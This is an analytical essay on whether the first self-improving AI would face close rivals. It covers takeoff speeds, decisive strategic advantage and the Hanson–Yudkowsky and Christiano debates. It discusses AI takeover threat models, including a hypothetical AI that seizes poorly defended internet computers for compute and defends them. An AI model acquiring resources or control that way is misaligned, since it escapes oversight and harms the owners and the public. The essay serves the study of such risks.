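# Would the first self-improving AI have close rivals? The number of frontier AI projects and the gaps between them

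## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves AI systems, and the improved systems make further improvements. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about where it would lead, and many think it could produce machines far more capable than any human organisation. Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe also assume that the first AI able to keep improving itself would get far ahead of all others, because few organisations are trying to build one and none is close behind the leader. If that assumption is wrong, several such AIs would develop side by side under different owners, and the arguments that depend on it need revising.

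An *AI project* is an organisation or state programme that trains its own advanced general AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples, but a bank that rents a model from one of them is not. The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the projects that build them. It includes unreleased systems, because a developer can use a new model in its own research before selling access to it.

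### Recursive self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, with each system better than the last at building AI. Suppose a model finds a training method that halves the *compute* (processing power for training, running and experimenting with AI systems) needed for a given level of performance. Its developer uses the freed compute to build a stronger model, which finds the next saving sooner.

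*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together. Self-improvement in this sense doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. The loop is recursive because the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes a system that gets better at its tasks from one that gets better at improving. For example, a model that learns to play stronger chess has become better at a task, but not at improving.

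Writers disagree about how much of the work the AI must do for the process to count as recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term even when humans still do almost all the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Companies disagree in the same way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* The article also reports that, by Anthropic's September 2026 figure, its AI, Claude, leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. So the claim that recursive self-improvement has already begun can be true on Ord's definition and false on Anthropic's.

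It is also not settled whether the loop would run away once closed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list four things that could slow it down: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but judge that it suggests an explosion is possible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found leading researchers in the area divided.

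### Takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by clock time. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares this scheme with about a dozen others, and their labels conflict. For example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff of a few years can therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Clock time is the useful measure here because a rival's lag is also a length of time.

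A takeoff can be *local*, happening inside one project, or *distributed* across many projects that trade or copy one another's advances. This is separate from how long the takeoff lasts. A fast takeoff need not be local, though people often assume it would be. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, rejects the local picture but still thinks that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months.

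### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means an advantage large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The United States alone had atomic bombs in 1945, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, notes that the Soviet Union, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, needed four more years to make one. Readers commenting on Katja Grace's (2014) *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, disagreed about whether that monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities would not have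 crippled it.

A decisive strategic advantage is relative to the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The same entry distinguishes the power to dominate from the power to destroy. Domination may require a position that no existing or future attack can overturn, which is the sense of "unassailable" that matters for rivals.

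*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, but might choose not to. Kokotajlo, for example, imagines a project that could take over the world but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. A singleton could also arise without conquest, if states agreed to form one.

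The number of close rivals matters because, if one project is far ahead of all others, a flaw in its AI could decide the outcome for everyone. Bostrom worries that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state goes wrong, other states can overtake it, intervene, or take in its emigrants, but a bad singleton would have no other states to do this. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let one unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, corrupt every AI that comes after it.

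Its owner's aims could do so too, even if the system worked exactly as intended. Chan and colleagues point out that governments, firms and the separate arms of a single government can restrain one another only while none is far ahead of the rest in making and carrying out plans. Close rivals would prolong that condition, and their AIs might restrain the leader's, though it is unclear whether rival AIs would protect humans. Rivals also bring dangers. Bostrom lists arms races among the problems that a singleton would solve, and Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive lead could tempt others to strike first.

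### What "few rivals" runs together

The claim that the first self-improving AI would have few rivals combines at least four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One part of the question is how many AI projects exist. This is the easiest part to measure but the least informative on its own. Copies of a model do not count as additional projects. Grace notes that an AI whose instances together outperformed the rest of humanity could still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control those instances.

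Another part of the question is how good the projects are. A common measure is the research group Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Such an index can only rank models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out any system a developer keeps to itself. A high general score also doesn't necessarily mean a model is very good at AI research, the skill that drives the self-improvement loop.

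The question also concerns how far apart the projects are in time. A *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, and the follower's *lag* is the same interval. Suppose takeoff lasts a year. A project two years ahead of nineteen others would have no close rival during that time, while a project two weeks ahead of its only competitor would have one.

The last term is *spillover*, the flow of one project's advances to others through publication, staff moves, imitation, purchase or theft. Releasing an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is a very direct form of spillover. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show how spillover affects the gaps between laboratories. In one case, three closed laboratories exchange little, and only the leader starts at the threshold where improvement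 sustains itself. The other two start below it, and the three laboratories' capabilities gradually diverge. When laboratories exchange more, the feedback spreads across the network. The parameters are illustrative, so the model is not a forecast, but it shows that the same number of laboratories can diverge or advance together depending on how much they exchange.

### The lead against the length of the takeoff

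A rival matters if it is a *near rival*, meaning a project that can reach the leader's stage before the leader becomes unassailable. The condition is $L < T$, where $L$ is the leader's lead and $T$ is the time the leader needs to become unassailable, counted from the start of its takeoff.

This simplified example assumes that the follower takes the same path as the leader exactly three months later, and that the leader becomes impossible to challenge on the day its takeoff ends.

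If takeoff lasts one week, the leader finishes while the follower still has about twelve weeks of ordinary work to do before its own takeoff starts. Even a hundred followers at that distance would not give the leader a close rival.

If takeoff lasts six months and the follower starts three months after the leader, two self-improving AIs with different owners will exist for the remaining three months. That gives the follower time to compete, bargain, or sell its help to a government that fears the leader.

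If takeoff lasts five years, the follower begins three months, or a twentieth of the way, into the leader's takeoff, and the two overlap for 57 months. Even a project two years behind would begin with three years of the leader's takeoff left. There are therefore many more relevant rivals than in a shorter takeoff, even though the number of projects and the gaps between them are the same.

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom estimated that some leading projects of the past were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. With leads of that size, no follower would catch up during a takeoff lasting days, but all of them would if it lasted many decades. The dispute is mainly about what Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff, a category broad enough to include both a six-month takeoff and a five-year one.

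Both simplifying assumptions can fail. The leader might become unassailable well before its takeoff ends. If two months of a five-year takeoff gave it the means to disable every other project's data centres, the follower three months behind would be too late. The leader might instead need much longer, because, as Chan and colleagues observe, even generally superhuman AI may have to wait for physical experiments and for supply chains of specialised materials. The lead can also change. Theft of the leader's model could cut a three-month lead to almost nothing, and strict secrecy could lengthen it.

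A follower that meets the condition is also not necessarily the leader's equal, because a lead in time differs from a *capability gap*, the difference in ability between two projects at the same moment. Suppose research ability, on some measure, doubles every $d$ months and the follower stays $L$ months behind. The leader is then $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as the follower. With a doubling time of six months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. The same three-month lead makes it 8 times as capable if the doubling time is one month, and about 8,000 times if it is one week. (Capability has no agreed unit, so these ratios only illustrate the mechanism.) Ord gives this as a reason to expect that recursive self-improvement would favour a winner-take-all outcome. Conversely, if progress stalled, a project a year behind could become almost as capable as the leader.

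The follower in the six-month case therefore looks worse off than the time gap alone suggests. If progress speeds up, the first half of the time may produce much less than half of the progress. So a rival must meet the condition $L < T$ to matter, but meeting it does not guarantee that the rival can hold the leader back.

### Three positions

The dispute took shape in an exchange of essays between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known defender of the local picture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the essays as a book.

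In the view associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a single project's AI would improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world before any other project could respond. Hanson and Christiano expect many projects to advance together, because projects trade and copy one another's advances and no small group out-innovates everyone else for long. Kokotajlo grants that takeoff would be gradual and shared, but argues that one project among close rivals could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the same lead in time matters more when progress is faster. He later wrote that his original argument "made a big mistake" and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

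## The case that the first self-improving AI would be alone

Yudkowsky made the case for a lone winner in late 2008, in a blog debate with Hanson later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a nickname for an AI's sudden rise in ability. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that crosses a threshold of self-improvement would improve very quickly, and that the gains would stay inside that AI because other AIs' designs would be too different to use them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without assuming incompatible designs, by comparing the likely length of takeoff with the gaps in past technology races.

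### A threshold in self-improvement

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of the 2008 posts, compares a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which escape while others split more atoms. The chain reaction grows if $k$, the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another, is above 1, and dies out if $k$ is below 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach $k = 1$ between its 56th and 57th layers, so one more layer of the same material was enough to change how the whole pile behaved.

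For an AI, $k$ would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement enables the AI to make. Suppose all improvements are equally useful and $k$ is 0.9. One improvement by the programmers then leads to ten, counting itself, because $1 + k + k^2 + \dots = 1/(1-k)$. If $k$ is 0.99, the total is a hundred. At $k = 1$ the sum has no limit, and the AI can keep improving without further help. An AI just below this threshold would still depend on its programmers, so outsiders might not notice how close it was.

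Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff" gives several reasons to expect a sudden change. One is the feedback from an AI improving its own intelligence. Human technology has improved roughly exponentially while human brains have stayed the same. If the minds doing the research also improved, he argues, progress should be faster than exponential. He thinks the feedback would either die out or accelerate rapidly, because a smooth, moderate takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

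Another reason is a sudden gain in computing power. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it has planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more machines. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, each later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. He likens this to adding uranium to a reactor, which can push it past the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction without changing how the atoms behave.

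He also points to human evolution. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a broadly similar anatomy, but humans can do far more. He calls this only a light suggestion that general intelligence has a threshold of its own. Finally, he expects a jump when an AI can do AI theory as well as human researchers, since it could then redesign every part of itself.

These reasons support a threshold better than they support a short takeoff. Above $k = 1$, the speed of growth depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on $k$. Yudkowsky notes that in some nuclear accidents the neutron output can double in a tenth of a second with $k$ at only 1.0006. Doubling at that value takes more than 1,100 generations of neutrons, but each generation is extremely short. If each cycle of AI improvement needed a three-month training run, and $k$ were 1.1, the number of improvements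 per cycle would take about 22 months to double. Yudkowsky declined to forecast the trajectory in numbers because he expected too many jumps and bottlenecks.

### Why the gains would stay in one system

Even in a fast takeoff, many AIs could advance together if improvements spread as quickly as AIs made them. Hanson expected something closer to past economic revolutions. In those revolutions, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, each new technology gave people a starting point for others. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky interprets Hanson's AI scenario as one in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy of AIs improves together although no single AI could do so alone.

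Yudkowsky doubts that the AIs would be so specialised. He thinks an AI that could do biology research at a human level could also learn many other jobs, because human abilities share much of their mental machinery. He compares an AI with only one such ability to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. If the leading AI is general, it has less need for skills developed elsewhere.

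He also thinks that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned, meaning the concepts and skills a system has already worked out rather than the raw data. In 2008 the programmer of a chess program could obtain a database of past games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program. Two AIs running identical code might each see an apple for the first time, form their own concept of it, and build further ideas on that concept, so that their thoughts would be in different "languages". The barrier would be much higher between AIs with different designs. It would usually be easier to share the data and let each AI learn from it separately, particularly as computing became cheaper.

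Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to improvements in an AI's code. An AI can modify its own code far more easily than it can sell the modification to an AI with different code. Some general algorithms would be worth trading, but an AI that could understand and install one would already be able to do AI theory, and he thinks the takeoff would begin at about that point. By the time AIs could trade improvements, it would therefore be too late for trade to keep them level.

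He says improvements would stay within the project that made them if the field at the time of takeoff were like the field of 2008, when AI projects had "completely incommensurable architectures".

Elsewhere in the debate he mentions another localising force, unrelated to architecture. Many projects can use a good design at once, but they can't all use the same computer. An AI that seized the internet's poorly defended machines could then defend them against other AIs.

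### A two-year takeoff

Yudkowsky expected a takeoff that people would regard as fast. In "What I Think, If Not Why" he measures time in the serial steps of a 2-gigahertz processor. A week is about $10^{15}$ steps and a century about $10^{19}$. He considers this a narrow range for something that runs at computer speed, so he sees no particular reason for a takeoff to fall within it. But he adds that his argument doesn't require a takeoff of a week, and two years would still be enough.

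This is a larger concession than it may appear. In a takeoff of a week, a lead of a few weeks would be enough to leave the leader alone, even if every project used the same design. In a two-year takeoff, a follower three months behind would overlap with the leader for 21 months. Something else must then hold the follower back, such as incompatible designs, secrecy, or a leader whose progress speeds up sharply near the end. The premise about incompatible designs therefore matters most in the slower takeoffs that Yudkowsky says his argument can accommodate. (Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years might be difficult but had been done before.)

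### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's answer depends on how long takeoff lasts. He considers it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. For a takeoff of months or years, he thinks there could easily be one project or several.

To estimate the speed, he treats the rate at which a system improves as a fraction:

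$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, most of the effort comes from people. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. After that, each gain in ability adds to the design effort, so progress speeds up unless further improvements become correspondingly harder to find. He expects recalcitrance to be low at about this stage, so he thinks a slow takeoff is unlikely.

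He then looks at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union to see how far ahead leaders usually are. His dates and approximate lags are as follows.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
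| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The lag for the fusion bomb doesn't fit the two dates beside it. It does fit the 36 months between the American test of November 1952 and the Soviet test of a comparable two-stage bomb in November 1955.)

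Three of the six lags are four months or less, and three are three years or more. None is close to the average of about 26 months. Bostrom's full table also lists other countries, most of which came much later. The United States put a person in space one month after the Soviet Union, and China did so 42 years after the Soviet Union. In most of these races, the leader had at most one close rival.

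Six races between the same two states are weak evidence for AI. Bombs and rockets need large physical plants, and Bostrom notes that followers often benefited from espionage and public information. He suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison. Academic researchers discovered two central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. The British could keep a secret lead of several years because the followers didn't know they were behind.

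Bostrom expects some minimum lag between projects even when followers can watch the leader closely. If two projects take different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch. He also lists differences in staff, leadership, infrastructure and luck as sources of lag.

#### Why an overlap may not save the follower

Two projects can go through takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader starts six months before its closest rival. Each project takes nine months to get from human-level ability to the crossover, where the AI begins driving its own improvement, and three more months to reach what he calls strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. The leader gets there in month 12, but the follower, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover only in month 15. Bostrom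 thinks this three-month gap would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom's example can be generalized. Let $a$ be the time from the start of takeoff to the crossover, $b$ the time from there to strong superintelligence, and $L$ the lead. The leader finishes at $a + b$, and the follower reaches the crossover at $L + a$. The leader therefore finishes before the follower crosses over if $b < L$, whatever the value of $a$. In Bostrom's example, $b$ is three months and $L$ is six. With a lead of two months, the follower would cross over one month before the leader finished. Even a takeoff of several years could have a single winner if the stage after the crossover was shorter than the lead.

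The example assumes the lead stays at six months. Grace observes that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A follower could use some of the same outside work and might close part of the gap during the first nine months. Bostrom's argument is more persuasive about the last three months, when the leader's AI does most of the work.

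Bostrom grants that imitation usually helps followers, but argues that the help can shrink as the gap grows. A project far behind may be unable to use the leader's latest advances because they build on technology it doesn't yet have, much as a cyclist who falls too far behind the rider in front loses the shelter from the wind. A leader could also guard its secrets better if AIs replaced its staff, because competitors would have no disgruntled employees to hire or bribe.

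Critics of the local picture accept part of this. In the discussion below Grace's summary, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely such changes are.

### Incompatible designs and today's field

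The leading projects now have related designs. Most frontier language models are variants of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Their developers also train them in broadly similar ways, first to predict large amounts of text and then with human feedback and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Developers of closed models keep many details secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly how similar the systems are. But they are much more alike than the designs proposed at AI conferences in 2008, when Yudkowsky could hardly imagine any two of those designs exchanging learned content.

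Learned content can now pass between AI projects too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of someone else's training and can train it further, which is close to the off-the-shelf product that Yudkowsky said nobody could buy. Developers can also train one model on text that another has written, which gives the models a common language even if their internal concepts differ. Yudkowsky's point about the two AIs and the apple still holds in a narrower sense, because engineers can't in general cut a skill out of one model's parameters and paste it into a separately trained model. But they can usually pass the skill on through examples instead.

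Yudkowsky's argument about code leaves out human researchers, who can already do AI theory and who carry improvements in method from one project to another. He considers trade between AIs, and concludes that those able to trade would already have taken off. But a researcher who reads a paper or changes employer can rebuild a training method on a different system before any AI understands it. This route might become too slow once an AI produces improvements faster than people can follow them. Until then, it helps to determine how many projects are near the threshold when the first one crosses it.

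Yudkowsky's condition doesn't hold today, and without it he can't infer that improvements would stay in one system for technical reasons. The condition could hold again if one project found a much better design and kept it secret, or if a self-improving AI redesigned itself until its advances were of no use to ordinary transformers. The second case would resemble Bostrom's cyclist, since the incompatibility would result from the lead rather than cause it.

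Much of the case holds even if rival projects have similar designs. The threshold would remain, because it concerns what happens inside one project. A takeoff of a few days would still leave followers no time to copy anything. In a slower takeoff, rivals could use the leader's improvements if they obtained them, but the leader can keep them secret. Control of computing power would also remain exclusive. Bostrom's arithmetic about the last stretch is unaffected too, provided that the lead survives until the crossover.

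Events since 2008 have only partly supported Yudkowsky. He rightly expected general systems: developers now train one model for programming, writing, mathematics and much else, rather than assembling the economy of narrow specialists that he attributed to Hanson. But he thought it unlikely that researchers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability with the AI contributing little to its own design, and said that if they did, it would count against him to some degree. Progress so far looks more like that path than like a small system that suddenly improves itself. Frontier projects also run on very large computer clusters already, which leaves less room for the sudden gain in hardware that he imagined.

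He more firmly rejected the idea that an AI pushed along in this way would pass the level of a very smart human and then keep improving smoothly, with no intelligence explosion. AI now does a growing share of AI research, but people still supervise it, so it is not yet known whether he was right.

### Whether the danger requires a local takeoff

Yudkowsky's case that humans would be in danger has never depended entirely on a single AI winning. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he supposes, for the sake of argument, that many AIs could trade code and insights, and that each got most of its improvements from outside. He thinks humans would still be left behind, because biological brains couldn't use any of these improvements. He compares humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. AIs that thought much faster than people would have little reason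 to trade with them, since explaining an idea to a human would take more time than the answer was worth.

His later work keeps both parts of this view. His 2013 technical report on takeoff, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint, refers to smarter-than-human "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups of agents. He still defended an abrupt change in a later exchange with Christiano, who had argued that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that the weaker version could give little warning. He pointed out that a nearly critical nuclear pile had existed an hour before the first critical one, and that earlier nuclear systems had produced little net power.

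*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it doesn't matter who wins the race to superintelligence. No developer knows how to control what its AI wants, so a careful winner would fare no better than a reckless one. If that is right, having several competitors would not make any of their systems safe. The argument does not address whether one project or several would reach superintelligence.

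Critics object that the number of projects and the speed of takeoff still matter, because in a gradual and shared transition developers could release imperfect systems, see what went wrong and correct the next version, as they have done with chatbots. Defenders of the book reply that there would still be a first time when AIs, alone or together, were able to take control. Practice on weaker systems might help, but before then nobody would have tested a method of control on AIs that could defeat it.

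## The case that many projects would advance together

Hanson doubts that one project could win alone because he thinks no project produces more than a small part of the progress it relies on. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, he rejects a scenario in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in AI software, which quickly leads it to several related ones. The team's AI would then become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together, even though everyone else is using their own AIs to work on the same problems. Hanson asks where such a large advantage would come from.

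### Many small gains

He began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It would develop tools that help improve one another, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective. Most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

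Yudkowsky replied, in his collected posts with Hanson, that Engelbart's inventions did too little to speed up his own inventing, so Engelbart's project was never near the threshold at which improvement sustains itself. That weakens the example, but it doesn't explain how a small project would reach the threshold so far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson asked the same question about Bostrom's version when *Superintelligence* came out. He takes intelligence to be the average ability to do many mental tasks. Each task uses many modules, the parts of a mind or program that do particular jobs, so a system that innovates well across a wide range of tasks needs thousands of good modules. That seems to him far more than one project could produce. He compares the lone superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" by himself. He adds that in nine years as an AI researcher he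 never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another.

An isolated project gives up the improvements it could get from others. As a simplified example, suppose twenty equal projects each make one useful improvement a month. A project that trades with all the others gains twenty a month. If it cuts itself off, it gains one, and would have to become nineteen times as productive to match the other nineteen, which still trade with each other. AI tools that speed up research don't change this ratio if every project has them. Hanson similarly argues that feedback gives a project little advantage if it works nearly as well outside the project as inside.

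A project might instead use everyone else's improvements and hide its own. In the example, it would gain twenty improvements a month while each of the others gained nineteen, an advantage of about 5%. Hanson replies that a secretive project would give up the money for further research that it could earn by selling access to its improvements. But the advantage from hiding grows as the number of projects falls. With five equal projects it would be 25%, and with two it would be 100%. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger when there are many projects than when there are few.

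The case also depends on projects continuing to need one another. In his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson says a local takeoff can happen only if a small group can keep producing, at will, all the advances its technology depends on, and if progress in that technology alone is enough to take over the world. He thinks futurists underestimate how much every part of a modern economy relies on the rest.

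Yudkowsky thinks this reliance could end. In one example, several states run brain emulations, software copies of human brains, at 10,000 times human speed. One state finds a way to make its emulations think 50% faster, fifty minutes before any other state does. Fifty minutes is about a year of thinking for the emulations, so that state gains half a year of research, perhaps enough to find the next improvement. Such a small lead wouldn't matter if using the discovery required a new chip factory. Hanson answered that automation wouldn't necessarily make any group self-sufficient, because groups could automate different parts of production and supply one another.

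### Shared designs and shared stakes

Hanson replies to Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs by saying that variety is normal in a young technology. In "Shared AI Wins" he cites steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes as examples. He argues that once people build working products, they learn which designs are better, and the popular ones become standard partly because so many others use them. A loner who starts from scratch then has to redo work that everyone else can reuse.

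In another post he lists about fifteen factors that affect how far ahead the best competitor finishes. Leaked information, common standards and reliance on one another's products narrow the gap. The gap widens if past wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. Having more competitors also shrinks the winner's lead over the runner-up, though it increases the lead over the average competitor.

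Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added two: how much the competitors' designs differ, and how quickly a competitor's output feeds its next improvement. He put most weight on these two and on cumulative advantage. Both men therefore accept that a close race is possible in principle, but disagree about which forces are strongest in AI. Hanson argues from history that one early form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, while farming and industry left much smaller differences between winners and losers. He attributes the smaller differences mainly to information leaking more easily.

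Projects could also choose to stay close by buying shares in one another or agreeing to exchange information. "Friendly Projects vs. Products" takes this idea from the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who can buy control of a threatening country instead of fighting it. Hanson thinks distrust is the main obstacle, and in "Total Tech Wars" he warns that it can be self-fulfilling. If every project expects its rivals to take everything, none will share, and each will race to dominate.

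Yudkowsky accepted that sharing could keep any one participant from pulling ahead in some technologies, such as nanotechnology. But he thought AI probably contains "upward cliffs", where one further discovery would let its finder take over the world, however freely everyone had traded before. Hanson replied that such a large exception to the history of technology needed a very good argument, and that he had not yet heard one.

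Hanson accepts that progress could jump suddenly in one case, brain emulation. An emulation that almost works isn't very useful, so the group that made the last breakthrough could gain enormous wealth if computers were already cheap enough to run many copies. He doesn't expect ordinary AI software to behave like this. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of large single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

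### Christiano's argument from continuity

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Hanson had expected brain emulations to come before other forms of advanced AI, which now looks unlikely, but Christiano's case doesn't depend on emulations.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. If many people are trying to make the original, and the worse version is almost as valuable, someone will make the worse version first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is excellent at it.

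*MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of discussions held in 2021, gives the example of Codex, an OpenAI model that turned plain-language descriptions into code. It sped up some programming without causing an intelligence explosion. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual path in which later AIs help choose the settings of new models, and near-human AIs eventually do most of the research.

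Christiano also argues that if a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could almost certainly have justified spending half as much six months earlier on an AI that would merely transform it. That investor would have made enormous profits for six months. In a well-funded field, more than one project should notice an opportunity this large and obvious.

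The main historical objection is the leap from chimpanzees to humans, which Yudkowsky takes as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold. Christiano replies that evolution was selecting for reproduction, not for the usefulness we care about, so usefulness could jump when it happened to help reproduction. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it opened one, but a competently run company would already have done so. AI developers are more like the competent company, because they are already trying to make their systems useful.

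But continuity alone doesn't produce close rivals. One company could build the mediocre AI, then the good one, then the excellent one, with no sudden jump and no competitor near it. Christiano's argument points to many projects only if several can afford to try and weaker systems earn enough to keep the followers in business.

### The 2021 exchange

In a September 2021 online chat, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. He argued that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact.

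Two of Yudkowsky's examples came from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, added only a little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did far better than specialists expected, even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. Yudkowsky argues that the ideas were scattered around the field but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He also pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not simply slower versions of the aeroplane that succeeded.

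AlphaFold 2 is more relevant to a crowded field than Bitcoin is. Few people were working on digital currencies before Bitcoin, and little money was at stake, so Christiano's argument wouldn't predict a smooth path. AlphaFold 2 is a harder case for him, because many research groups were working on protein structure and comparing their results. But the other groups were mostly academic laboratories without DeepMind's resources.

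Christiano had asked for historical examples in his essay because he thought such jumps were uncommon. He also thought AI applications, the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on single key insights. Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology suddenly advanced by many years' worth of its previous progress. According to *MIRI Conversations*, they found ten events that caused large and robust jumps across 38 trends. They had searched for trends likely to contain jumps, so their results don't show how common jumps are. One commenter tried to estimate this and got 24%. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps as low as 5%.

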